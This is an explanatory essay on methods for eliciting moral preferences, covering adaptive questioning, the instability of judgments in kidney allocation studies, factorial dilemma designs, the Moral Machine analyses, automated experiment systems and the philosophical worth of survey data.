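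The models also kept to issues the text had already spelled out. Hong and Yoon matched 3,826 contributions to passages in three chapters and found that the models drew most often on passages that named a philosophical problem outright, rather than on events whose meaning the reader had to work out. If a researcher gives an interviewing model a hospital's allocation policy as background, the model's questions may likewise stay close to the considerations in the policy. A simple check would be to have a second model write questions without seeing the policy.

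### When two options are too few

The either/or form is a particular problem for dilemmas, because people may prefer an option that isn't offered. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something from both sides. The other reframed the conflict, for instance by bringing in a person or institution the original left out. For the stolen loaf, a compromise might be to take it and pay later, and a reframed option might be to ask the shop for its unsold bread.

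Five people judged each dilemma. One of the added options was the most popular choice in about 61% of dilemmas. Since two of the four options were new, random choices would have given about 50%, so the preference for the new options was real but modest. This preference came entirely from the compromises, which won 36% of dilemmas, while the reframed options won 25%, no more than chance. The extra options also changed which values people's choices appeared to express. In the dilemmas based on film plots, the share of choices that a model classified as expressing wisdom rose by 5.8 percentage points, while the shares for justice and truthfulness fell by 3.7 and 3.5 points. A program that offers only two options may therefore record that someone puts justice first when they would have preferred a compromise.

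Models can write good additional options when told to. Evaluators generally preferred the alternatives written by three leading models to those written by people, although the models' suggestions tended to be less practical. But simulated respondents are a poor guide to how popular such options will be. On average, fifteen models chose an added option 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% when GPT-5 had. People chose the added options 60% and 62% of the time, so they showed hardly any sign of the models' preference, though the comparison is not exact because the two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas.

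A question with only two options is still useful for measuring a trade-off. Someone who would take the loaf and pay later has not shown whether hunger or property matters more to them when they can't pay. The program can first offer the compromise and a space for the participant's own suggestion, then ask what they would do if neither were available. The first answer shows whether the participant accepts the dilemma as stated, and the second gives the comparison needed for the calculation.

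## What unstable moral judgments do to the method

When a program chooses each question based on earlier answers, a misleading answer distorts the program's model of the person and affects which questions the person gets next. Keswani and colleagues point out that active learning therefore depends on three assumptions: the person's preferences stay the same during the questioning, the program's type of model can represent those preferences, and the answers contain little random noise.

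People often form a view on an unfamiliar question while they are answering it, so at the start there may be no settled preference to measure. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Four changed their minds about something while explaining their reasons. One had said that a patient's future work hours shouldn't count, then began using them as a sign of quality of life.

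Half the participants also used features in ways that a weighted sum cannot represent. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and others considered dependents only if the patient was young. Six participants lacked confidence in their judgments. One chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

### The same patients over ten sessions

Boerstler and colleagues used their ten daily sessions of 60 kidney comparisons to measure how often people contradict themselves. They ran two studies and analysed only the volunteers who gave at least 300 answers, 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. Most comparisons were random, but the same six appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice per session in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions to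 make these six harder to recognise.

Three of the repeated pairs in the second study had an obvious answer. Participants almost all agreed on these, and on average they gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three contested pairs, they went against their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time on average. Participants in the first study did so 10% of the time on its one clearly contested pair. The researchers summarize the instability on contested pairs as 10% to 18%, a slightly wider range than these averages. Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

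Carelessness does not explain this inconsistency well. A window asked participants in the second study to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Answers that went against a person's usual choice also took longer. On the pair that divided participants most evenly, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. The number of differences between the patients does not explain the inconsistency either, since the patients in one of the pairs with an obvious choice differed on all five features.

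The best explanation for the instability was that some choices were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and calculated how far apart the two patients' scores were. On contested pairs, the correlation between this gap and the person's stability was .43. The calculation is partly circular, because the repeated pairs helped determine the weights, and someone who wavers on a pair will tend to get weights that give the two patients similar scores.

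To see whether the weights themselves changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session. They then checked how often two models predicted the same choice across all possible comparisons. The table shows the averages for the second study.

| Models compared | Random forest (flexible) | Logistic regression (linear) |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of an artificial participant who never breaks a fixed list of rules | 88.6% | 89.3% |
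| Two sessions of the same real person | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Two different people | 73.4% | 77.7% |

The artificial participant scores below 100% because 60 answers are too few to fit a model exactly. Real people score lower still, which Boerstler and colleagues take as evidence that people change how they decide. But the artificial participant answered with perfect consistency, so a person with fixed weights and noisy answers would also score below it. The surprisingly small difference between the second and third rows probably understates how much more people resemble themselves than each other, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and were therefore more accurate than the single-session models.

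### Asking where answers are least repeatable

A rule that picks the pair nearest a tie will ask the questions that people answer least consistently. Those answers also reveal the most about how a person trades one feature off against another, so the program can't simply avoid those questions.

Suppose that two sets of weights are equally likely and predict opposite choices on a close call. A perfectly reliable answer would provide 1 bit of information. If 14% of answers go against the person's usual choice, it provides only 0.42 bits. Close calls are still worth asking about, because if one option were obviously better, the person would answer much more consistently but the answer would provide no information about the weights. However, the one or two answers in ten that go against the person's usual choice could mislead a program that treats every answer as reliable. BALD, the rule that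 picks the question with the highest expected information gain, allows for inconsistency, but only as much as is built into its model.

### Simulated people with known weights

Nobody knows a real person's true weights, so Keswani and colleagues simulated people whose weights they did know. In each setting, 50 simulated people answered 5 to 50 comparisons between cases with 3 to 15 features, each ranging from 1 to 10. They compared random questions with two active methods, BALD and the rule that picks the pair nearest the boundary. They scored each method by how well the final model predicted the simulated person's choices on 1,000 new comparisons.

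Both active methods beat random questions when all three assumptions held, so the researchers broke the assumptions one at a time.

| Problem | Where active learning still did better than random questions | Where it did no better, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| The person's weights change once | BALD with five features; both methods when the change was mild | Both methods with ten features and a large, late change |
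| The program uses the wrong type of model | Both methods when the mismatch was small | Both methods when the mismatch was large |
| Noise in the answer | BALD, even with heavy noise | The boundary rule with heavy noise |
| Noise in the weights | Both methods when the noise was very small | Both methods at almost every noise level tested |

Researchers have good reason to use BALD when they have few features, a roughly suitable model and participants who waver mainly on close calls. The advantage of active learning over random questions also grew when answers became less noisy during the session, as they might for someone getting used to the task.

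### A person who drops a feature halfway through

In the simulations of preference change, each person changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some kept only their most important feature, some kept one at random, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights.

Earlier questions can mislead the program. Suppose, for example, that a person starts out treating one extra dependent as worth 28 months on the waiting list. Each question compares a patient who has one more dependent with a patient who has waited longer. The program assumes answers are reliable and always asks about the middle of the range that remains possible. After three questions, the person stops caring about waiting time and considers only dependents.

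| Question | Extra wait of the second patient | Person chooses | Program's estimate of what a dependent is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 months | The longer wait | Under 48 months |
| 2 | 24 months | The dependent | 24 to 48 months |
| 3 | 36 months | The longer wait | 24 to 36 months |
| *The person drops waiting time* | | | |
| 4 | 30 months | The dependent | 30 to 36 months |
| 5 | 33 months | The dependent | 33 to 36 months |
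| 6 | 34.5 months | The dependent | 34.5 to 36 months |

All six answers fit a person who has always valued a dependent at about 35 months of waiting. The program assigns this explanation a higher and higher probability, although for this person no length of wait would now outweigh a dependent. A question about a 60-month wait would reveal the change at once, but the program never asks it because the first answer seemed to settle it. If the last three questions had used random waits of up to six years, there would have been a seven-in-eight chance that at least one exceeded 36 months and produced an answer the program treated as impossible.

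Programs that allow for mistakes can recover from this problem, and in the simulations BALD often did. When judgments depended on five features and the most important one changed after ten questions, BALD overtook random selection again within ten more questions on average. The boundary rule took longer. Even when people switched to entirely new weights for the five features, BALD pulled ahead within 20 questions.

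Recovery was much harder with ten features. When people dropped all but their most important feature after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did about as well as random selection or worse for the rest of the session. The program had twice as many weights to relearn. After a change at question 30, only 20 questions were left, and the 30 old answers still counted fully. Those answers harmed the active methods more than random selection because the program had chosen the questions to estimate the old weights and kept using the answers to choose new ones. Random selection also leaves outdated answers in the data, but they do not affect which questions come next.

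The size of the change also mattered. When people went from all their features to their top four, or the reverse, both active methods recovered and beat random questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight or ignoring the first few. Either helps if the early answers are out of date, but wastes good data if the person was only wavering.

### When the program has the wrong kind of model

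The second set of simulations kept people's preferences fixed but gave the program a model that could not fully represent them. The program always modeled preferences as a weighted sum of features. Some simulated people instead followed a short decision tree, a series of if-then rules such as treating everyone over 50 alike. Others let the importance of one feature depend on another, or used features that were not available to the program.

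A few such interactions between features did little harm, and active learning was still ahead after 30 questions when there were far fewer interactions than features. With more interactions or more hidden features, every method became less accurate and active learning's advantage shrank. For people who followed decision trees, BALD was slightly better than random questions when there were many features, but neither active method had an advantage when there were few. The answer to a question that best separates two weighted sums may give little information about a threshold at age 50.

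How much this matters for real people depends on what the model is for. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) reused the kidney answers that Boerstler's team had collected. The researchers fitted models to 70% of each person's answers and used them to predict the rest. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, was right 90% of the time in the first study and 89% in the second. A model that allowed thresholds and interactions was right 90% of the time in both.

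The two models could still describe the same person very differently. For one participant, the more flexible model showed that having any dependents mattered far more than how many, and that years of life gained counted only for patients with no dependents. The simpler model, a weighted sum, captured neither pattern, yet it predicted 76% of this person's choices, compared with 78% for the flexible model. A hospital that only wanted predictions would lose little by using the simpler model, but if it also wanted to explain its policy in terms of people's own reasons, it could describe those reasons wrongly.

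These results are reassuring about prediction, but they do not test active learning. The models had hundreds of answers per person, mostly to random pairs, many of which have a clear winner under any sensible model. An active learning program may have only 30 answers, many of them about pairs with no clear winner, where the two types of model are most likely to disagree.

Some moral views cannot be recovered from comparisons of two patients. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) give the example of someone who wants an allocation rule not to harm any protected group disproportionately. Whether choosing patient A is fair in this sense depends on who receives the other kidneys, which the question doesn't mention. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest views of this kind cannot be detected from such answers, however many the program collects.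 Choosing better comparisons cannot solve this, so the researcher has to ask about the policy as a whole.

### Noise in the answer and noise in the weights

Keswani and colleagues simulated two kinds of noise. Response noise enters after the person has scored both patients, as if they misjudged which score was higher. Preference noise changes the weights, so the person may value a dependent more in one question than in the next.

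Suppose someone gives a feature a weight of 0.5, and two patients differ only by one point on that feature. Their scores are 0.5 apart. If response noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the person picks the "wrong" patient about 16% of the time. If the weight has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead, the result is the same. Now suppose the patients differ by eight points, so their scores are 4 apart. Response noise of 0.5 will almost never reverse the choice, but noise in the weight still reverses it 16% of the time, because the weight falls below zero equally often.

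A program can reduce the effect of response noise by asking about patients who differ more. BALD does this, and at a noise level of 2 it outperformed random questions after as few as 20 comparisons. The boundary rule keeps choosing near-ties, and it lost its advantage as the noise grew. Larger differences do not help with preference noise, because they magnify the noise along with the signal.

Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers scaled the noise. The simulation multiplied noise in the weights by the differences between the patients, which could be as large as nine points per feature. The same setting therefore disturbed the gap between two random patients' scores about four times as much when the noise was in the weights, so a setting of 2 meant about 8 points of noise instead of 2. With five features, the gap itself was typically about five points. The results do not show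 that noise in the weights would be so much worse if both kinds disturbed the scores equally.

It is also unclear which kind of instability real people have. Participants in the kidney study answered the obvious pairs very consistently, which is consistent with response noise but also with moderate changes in the weights. Such changes would not have reversed the choice, because nearly every feature in those pairs favoured the same patient. A better test would repeat pairs in which a large advantage on one feature outweighs a smaller disadvantage on another.

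### Change or noise in 404 people

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) published a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, in November 2025. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 kidney comparisons, with eight features per patient. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often on harder ones. The researchers estimated how hard a pair was for each person from the other comparisons only, which removes the circularity in the earlier result. Close calls were still linked to instability.

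People also differed in how they changed. The researchers split participants at the median on how steady their answers were and on how well the models fitted to their separate sessions agreed. The 147 people who scored higher on both gradually relied more on their most important feature, much like the simulated people who dropped all their other features. The 153 who scored lower on both continued to use many features, and the weights they gave them shifted considerably from session to session. Because the groups come from a median split, their sizes do not show how many people are unstable in an absolute sense.

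Models fitted to each person's own answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the less steady group than for the steadier one. For the less steady group, error also grew with the number of questions since the training session, and this increase was significant for three of the four sessions tested. An early set of answers may therefore be a poor guide to later choices for the people whose views are hardest to predict.

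Someone who comes to rely on a single feature may be tired, or may have worked out what they think. Their earlier answers represent them better if they are tired, and their later ones do if they have thought it through. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers usually can't tell which has happened from choices alone, and that they need people's reasons as well.

The study used random comparisons, so it does not show whether active learning would have worked better or worse with these participants. The closest evidence comes from Johnston and colleagues, whose participants preferred the COVID-19 policy recommended after selected questions more often than the one recommended after random questions. Choosing questions well can therefore help despite any inconsistency in people's answers within one sitting of 20 questions. The experiment could not show what happens when people's views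 change from one day to the next.

### Letting people say that they cannot decide

Some of the noise on close calls may come from making people choose. Flanigan and Si re-examined the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision in 18, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was hard. They also counted hedging as a sign, so this is a generous measure.

They then simulated what happens when BALD chooses questions for people who are sometimes undecided but have to pick a patient anyway. The simulated people resolved their indecision in one of three ways, while the program assumed they were answering normally. The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The table shows how much worse the resulting choices were, as a share of the difference between the best and worst available choice.

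| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| By flipping a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important feature that clearly separated the patients | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is small because most choices have a fairly clear answer even with imperfect weights. But a hospital that checked only average accuracy could miss a few cases where its software went badly against the person's values. Picking the patient most like oneself did the most damage because it consistently pushed the weights in one direction, whereas the errors from coin flips partly cancel out.

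Letting people answer "I can't decide" avoids these distortions and gives the program extra information. If someone cannot choose between one more dependent and 28 more months of waiting, the two must be worth about the same to them. If they choose the dependent, their answer shows only that it is worth more than 28 months, which could be 29 months or 200.

In simulations with a moderate amount of indecision, a program that used people's "undecided" answers reduced the total error in the weights to 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. The error was 0.34 when the program discarded those answers, and 0.16 when people had to choose, even though they chose exactly as the program's model assumed. A single "undecided" option worked almost as well as separate options for "both are equal" and "I'm torn". Forced choices did better only when people were undecided about nearly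 everything.

These simulated people reported their indecision honestly, apart from some random noise. Real people may also use the option to avoid a tiring or unpleasant choice, and the program would then treat two patients as nearly equal when the person had hardly compared them. In the experiment by McElfresh and colleagues, participants flipped the coin in about 30% of their answers, so the program's results could be wrong even if only a modest share of those flips were made to avoid choosing.

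## Finding out why a scenario divides people

When half of respondents approve of an action and half don't, a researcher knows that people disagree but not why. Suppose a river is rising towards five houses. An engineer can stop them from flooding by opening a gate, but the water will ruin a farmer's harvest, and the farmer has refused permission. In a survey, 50% of people call opening the gate acceptable. The best question to ask next depends on why people disagree.

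| What people differ over | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Some doubt that the gate will keep the houses dry | Assure one group that it will, and compare their answers with those of a group that gets no assurance |
| How they read the scenario | Some assume that the farmer will receive compensation | Ask people what they assumed, then rewrite the scenario |
| Which features matter | Some think the farmer's refusal counts, and others ignore it | Change only whether the farmer agrees |
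| Values | Everyone cares about both the houses and the refusal, but some care more about one of them | Vary the number of houses to see where each person's answer changes |

The philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied the ethics of Native American communities, made a similar point in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, he thought that knowing that people's moral opinions differ could not alone settle whether moral relativism is true, because those people may only have different beliefs about the facts.

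More evidence can resolve a disagreement about facts, but people who disagree about values may have to bargain. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to sort the premises of arguments in podcast interviews about AI into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. One guest reported that AI companions made people less lonely. Another did not dispute the measurements but questioned whether companionship from a machine is what matters, so another study of loneliness would not narrow their disagreement. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. Asking people for their reasons may therefore miss the value that divides them.

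Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest ways to detect ignorance and confusion among people answering the kidney surveys. Researchers can give groups different amounts of information and see whether their answers differ. They can also describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when all nine are listed, the long description may have confused them, or the added features may have changed how much that feature matters.

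A scenario can divide people for several reasons at once. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies the reasons people label the same text differently, notes that different social groups can read an ambiguous sentence differently. Values can still explain much of a split. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) grouped answers to moral questions by the values behind them, and most of the disagreement disappeared within the groups. This result is partly circular when the groups come from people's stated reasons, since a reason for an answer usually reveals the answer.

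### Four versions of the flood

Experimental philosophers test whether a feature of a scenario matters by changing only that feature. They randomly assign people to different versions, so any difference in the answers beyond sampling error comes from the change. A factorial experiment varies two or more features in every combination, which also shows whether the effect of one depends on another.

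In the flood scenario, the harm to the farmer is a means if the field has to fill with water to lower the river, and a side effect if the gate sends the water out to sea and some spills onto the field on the way. A wall around the field would defeat the plan only in the first case. The harm can also be avoidable, if the field will stay dry unless someone opens the gate, or unavoidable, if a broken bank upstream will flood it anyway.

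The table shows invented results for the four versions. The original scenario is the one in which the harm is an avoidable means.

| Share who call opening the gate acceptable | Harm avoidable | Harm unavoidable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means | 50% | 78% | 64% |
| Harm is a side effect | 70% | 82% | 76% |
| Average | 60% | 80% | |

The main effect of a feature is the difference between its two averages. Making the harm a side effect has a main effect of 76 − 64 = 12 percentage points, and making it unavoidable has a main effect of 80 − 60 = 20 points. The interaction measures how much one feature's effect depends on the other feature. Making the harm a side effect adds 20 points when the harm is avoidable but only 4 when it isn't, so the interaction is 20 − 4 = 16 points. The main effect of 12 points describes neither situation well. People object to using the field as a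 means mainly when it would otherwise have stayed dry.

The results also help explain the original split. Of every 100 people, 50 reject the original plan, but only 18 reject it when the harm is an unavoidable side effect. At least 32 of the 50 objectors would therefore accept the plan with both changes. The remaining 18 may object because the farmer refused, so the next experiment should include a version in which the farmer agrees.

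With 200 people per version, the margin of error is about 6 points for each main effect and 12 for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as a main effect would take four times as many people.

Changing a feature of a scenario also changes its wording, which can affect answers by itself. To deal with this problem in tests of language models, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses five paraphrases of each scenario that keep every morally relevant fact the same. It combines these with five levels of one quantity, such as the size of a chemical spill, and three levels of agreement among the people involved, which makes 75 versions. The same design would work in a survey of people. If their answers vary as much between paraphrases as between levels of the feature, the researcher can't tell whether the feature or the wording caused the difference.

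Language models can draft such versions, but people need to answer them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) changed one letter in a sentence about someone who cut off an elder's beard, turning "to shame him" into "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, where negative numbers mean immoral. The rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. A researcher who tested only that model would have concluded that the motive hardly matters.

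### Fifty stories from one template

An experiment on one story may produce a result that holds only for that story. To find out whether a feature matters more generally, researchers need many stories with the same structure. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4 to write such stories for *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024). They started from a diagram of what causes what in a dilemma. GPT-4 filled in the person, the action, the harm, the benefit and any other cause of the harm, and a program joined the pieces into a story.

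Each of the 50 scenarios had eight versions, for a total of 400 items. The versions differed in whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether the main character caused it or failed to prevent it. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but residents won't be able to use it for a while. In the unavoidable version, a city mandate would have closed the park anyway. In the failure-to-prevent version, a colleague renovates the park and Noor doesn't stop it.

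Fränken and colleagues tested ten of the scenarios on people. First, 80 participants rated how bad the harms and how good the benefits were, to check that the two were roughly matched. Another 100 participants then judged the 80 items with mild harms and benefits, which gave about 20 ratings per item. These participants found the action less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was avoidable or when it was a means rather than a side effect. On permissibility, the estimated effect of avoidability (0.24) was more than twice the effect of the harm being a means (0.09).

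Earlier research found that people judge causing harm more harshly than allowing it, but this experiment found no clear effect of that kind, and the small difference in permissibility ratings went the other way. In these stories, failing to prevent harm meant failing to stop another person, which people may judge differently from failing to stop a runaway trolley.

All the effects were weaker than in earlier studies. Fränken and colleagues suggest that readers may have assumed somebody else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, which would make an "avoidable" harm seem unavoidable. Some readers may also have seen the residents' disappointment as a side effect in both versions, because it does nothing to improve the park. GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers had to generate them separately and check them. A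 template makes it easy to write hundreds of items, but people still have to check that each version changes what the researcher meant to change.

### Finding a principle that nobody thought to test

A factorial experiment can test only the features that a researcher thought of. When a large set of answers already exists, researchers can search it for features they missed. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, did this with data from the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars that cannot avoid killing someone. Players decide whether the car should stay on course or swerve. They made about forty million decisions in more than 200 countries and territories, and Agrawal and colleagues used the 15.2 million that involved a choice between two groups of pedestrians.

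The method has four steps:

1. **Fit a flexible predictor.** A neural network learns to predict people's choices without any theory of morality.
2. **Fit a simple theory.** Here, each of 20 types of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, has a value, and the program adds up the values on each side. It subtracts a penalty if saving that side requires the car to swerve, and another if the pedestrians are crossing illegally.
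3. **Compare the two.** The researchers look for the dilemmas where the theory's predictions differ most from the network's, work out which principle the theory lacks, and add it. They repeat this until the theory predicts about as well as the network.
4. **Test the new principles** on new people.

The obvious alternative to step 3 is to look for the largest gaps between the theory and the raw data. But those gaps include noise:

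average (data − theory)² = average (truth − theory)² + variance of the noise

With a huge number of dilemmas, the largest gaps between the theory's predictions and people's choices are mostly the noisiest. The largest came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 players chose to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% made that choice. The theory had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, so changing the theory to fit this result would have made it worse. Agrawal and colleagues call the result noise, though with 649 answers a fault in the data seems more likely than chance.

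The network smooths out such oddities because it learns from many similar dilemmas at once, but it needs a lot of data to do so. On small samples it predicted worse than the simple theory, so comparing the two would have been misleading.

The largest gaps between the theory's predictions and the network's fell into groups. In one group, a person was crossing illegally in front of the car, and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. In one of these dilemmas, 30% of players let the car hit the person. The network predicted 27%, but the theory predicted 70%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers therefore added a principle that people come before animals, whoever is breaking the law. Another group of errors suggested a principle of favouring the young over the old.

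These were two of six contrasts the game's designers had built in. Agrawal and colleagues added all six, then went through three more rounds.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties (the starting theory) | 75.6% |
| Adding the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| Adding finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
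| Adding combinations of two principles | 76.4% |
| Adding combinations of three principles | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Always predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The gain of 1.2 percentage points is small, but it made the theory as accurate as the network, and a person can read the resulting theory. The last row shows that about a fifth of the answers went against the majority's choice in the same dilemma. A theory based only on features of the dilemma can't explain those answers, because that requires information about the people who gave them.

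The researchers then recruited about 2,000 new participants to test three patterns, and registered their predictions in advance. This matters because a search through millions of answers will always turn up some patterns by chance.

- People were less willing to save a criminal than other humans when the alternative was a dog. The difference was between 11 and 28 percentage points, depending on the comparison.
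- People were more forgiving of a child who crossed illegally alone than of one who did so with an adult. Three of the four differences that the researchers predicted appeared.
- When there was no signal to show whether a crossing was legal, people gave women and athletes in front of the car the benefit of the doubt. They treated men and large people almost as if they were crossing illegally. All four predicted differences appeared.

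The new tests used the same kind of pictures as the game, so they confirm the patterns in people's judgments of such pictures, but not in their judgments of real accidents.

### AI systems that run the experiments

In the Moral Machine study, people spotted the missing principle and designed the new experiments. Since 2025, researchers have also given these steps to AI systems. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) used Centaur, a model trained to imitate human behaviour, to find the gaps in a simple theory, and a reasoning model to revise it. The revised theories predicted people's choices about as well as the noise in the data allowed. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) reported that AI agents had carried out whole studies with human participants, although most of the researchers work for the company that owns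 the system.

The experiments closest to the kidney comparisons are in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026). People chose between two products that several experts of differing reliability had rated. Language models proposed competing theories of how people choose and designed an experiment for which two of the theories made different predictions. The system ran the experiment online, and a model then revised or replaced the weaker theory. Over five rounds and 250 participants, the best theory's average squared error fell from 0.093 to about 0.010. The system also proposed that each additional point of an expert's rating matters less than the one before, and a preregistered study with new participants confirmed this.

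The same method could test why people disagree about kidney patients. Under one theory, any dependent might give a patient a strong claim, while under another, each extra dependent might strengthen the claim by the same amount. Comparing patients with one dependent to patients with four would distinguish the two theories. But the system is biased towards textbook theories. When Jagadish and colleagues simulated people who followed a single expert or went against the majority of experts, the system needed up to 20 rounds to find a theory that produced similar behaviour. It might be just as slow to discover an unusual moral principle.

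In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) chose their questions by expected information gain. Their system found theories that predicted people better than the leading published ones in three areas, including judgements of which sequences of coin flips look random. The best theory of these judgements had 17 parameters for the whole group and six more for each person, while the most complex published theory had seven in total. A theory this complex may predict moral choices well without giving a reason that the people who made them would recognise.

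Researchers have not yet applied any of these systems to moral judgment. For a moral question, a researcher should also check each new version before participants see it, because GPT-4's trouble with means and side effects shows that a model can easily change the wrong thing.

### Does it matter what people think?

An experiment can explain people's judgments without showing that those judgments are right. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects that AI researchers use survey answers as a proxy for moral facts. For example, several of the researchers behind the Moral Machine proposed using its data to automate ethical decisions by a kind of vote. A car that followed the players' judgments would protect a criminal less than other people when the alternative was hitting a dog, even though the players' answers don't show that it should.

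LaCroix thinks the purpose of a dilemma is to vary a situation until people's intuitions change, and then to ask which feature made the difference. The flood experiment does this, so his objection applies only if someone treats the 50% or the 82% as a score for how right the engineer is. He also thinks dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, but his argument doesn't depend on that, because a survey may be unable to supply the right answer to a hard question even when there is one.

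Someone who thinks there are no moral facts might reply that public acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix accepts that survey data would then be the right tool, but says that researchers often present a measure of public opinion as a measure of ethics.

Another reply appeals to reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named in 1971. A person compares their judgments about cases with their general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. Surveys can reveal conflicts to work on. Nearly all the participants in the kidney surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe said that gender should not affect who gets a kidney, yet Moral Machine players favoured women over men. These were different people making different decisions, but anyone who holds both views has to give one up or explain why gender matters on the road and not in the hospital. Survey results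 can't settle which to do, and a person can make all their views consistent and still be wrong. Rawls also meant the method for considered judgments, and quick answers in an online game may not qualify.

Experiments can also give reasons to distrust some judgments. For example, people blame a drunk driver more if he hits someone than if he gets home safely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Kneer and Machery (2019) which suggest that this comes from hindsight bias. Once people know that an accident happened, they overestimate how likely it was and judge the driver more negligent. If so, the difference in blame is poor evidence that luck matters morally. Moral Machine players gave athletes, but not large people, the benefit of the doubt, which looks like a similar error.

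This kind of argument still needs a moral premise about which influences are irrelevant. Nearly everyone agrees that body size should not affect whether a pedestrian seems to be breaking the law. Peter Singer has made a much more controversial argument, that we should dismiss the intuition against pushing someone in front of a trolley because it comes from an emotional aversion to harming people. A critic can answer that the aversion responds to something that matters. Experiments can therefore weaken the case for a judgment more easily than they can show which judgment is right.

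Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that the public pays for public hospitals, which gives people some right to have their values represented, and that a hospital that ignores those values may lose their support. This argument from democratic legitimacy does not claim that the public is right. It is a good reason to ask people how to allocate kidneys, but a weaker reason to follow them when a majority would deny some patients fair treatment.

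To deal with that problem, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose leaving out features that the public considers irrelevant, such as race, and predicting what people would say if they were informed, rational and impartial. They treat the predicted judgments as evidence of what is right, not as what makes it right. But the more a program corrects people's answers, the weaker the case that it represents them, because nobody gave the corrected answers. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that basing policy on such idealised views would be controversial.

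Some philosophers think the untrained public is the wrong group to ask. Their argument, known as the expertise defence, is that philosophers have practice in noticing the relevant details of a case and ignoring the rest, much as a doctor reads an X-ray better than a patient does. But there is no independent way to check a moral verdict, as there is when a surgeon's findings confirm or contradict a doctor's reading. Training may also favour students who already share their teachers' intuitions. LaCroix makes a similar point about a famous set of thought experiments on knowledge, arguing that we learn more about philosophers than about knowledge from their success. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found in experiments that the order in which cases were presented influenced professional philosophers' judgments.

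Experts can be better than the public at giving reasons, even if their intuitions are no more reliable. A philosopher might point out that the flood plan uses the farmer's field as a means and explain why that matters. Researchers can show people who approved of opening the gate this argument and the best reply to it, then see how many change their minds.

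## Choosing questions for surveys and deliberating groups

A program that questions one person only has to choose the next question, but one that surveys a population also has to choose who answers it, because few budgets are large enough to ask everyone everything. Collecting more answers gives a more precise estimate of how divided people are, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement.

### Dividing 1,000 answers between two questions

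Suppose a health authority can collect 1,000 answers to two yes-or-no questions. A pilot suggests that people split 50/50 on whether dependents should count and 95/5 on whether hospitals should ignore gender. The variance of an estimated share is p(1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the share answering yes and n is the number of answers. The authority wants the smallest total:

0.25 ÷ n₁ + 0.0475 ÷ n₂, where n₁ + n₂ = 1,000

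The total is smallest when moving one answer from either question to the other would lose as much precision as it gains. That happens when each question's number of answers is proportional to its standard deviation, which is √0.25 = 0.50 for the divided question and √0.0475 = 0.218 for the agreed one. The divided question then gets 1,000 × 0.50 ÷ 0.718 = 696 answers, and the agreed one gets 304. Survey statisticians use the same rule, called Neyman allocation, to divide a sample between groups of people.

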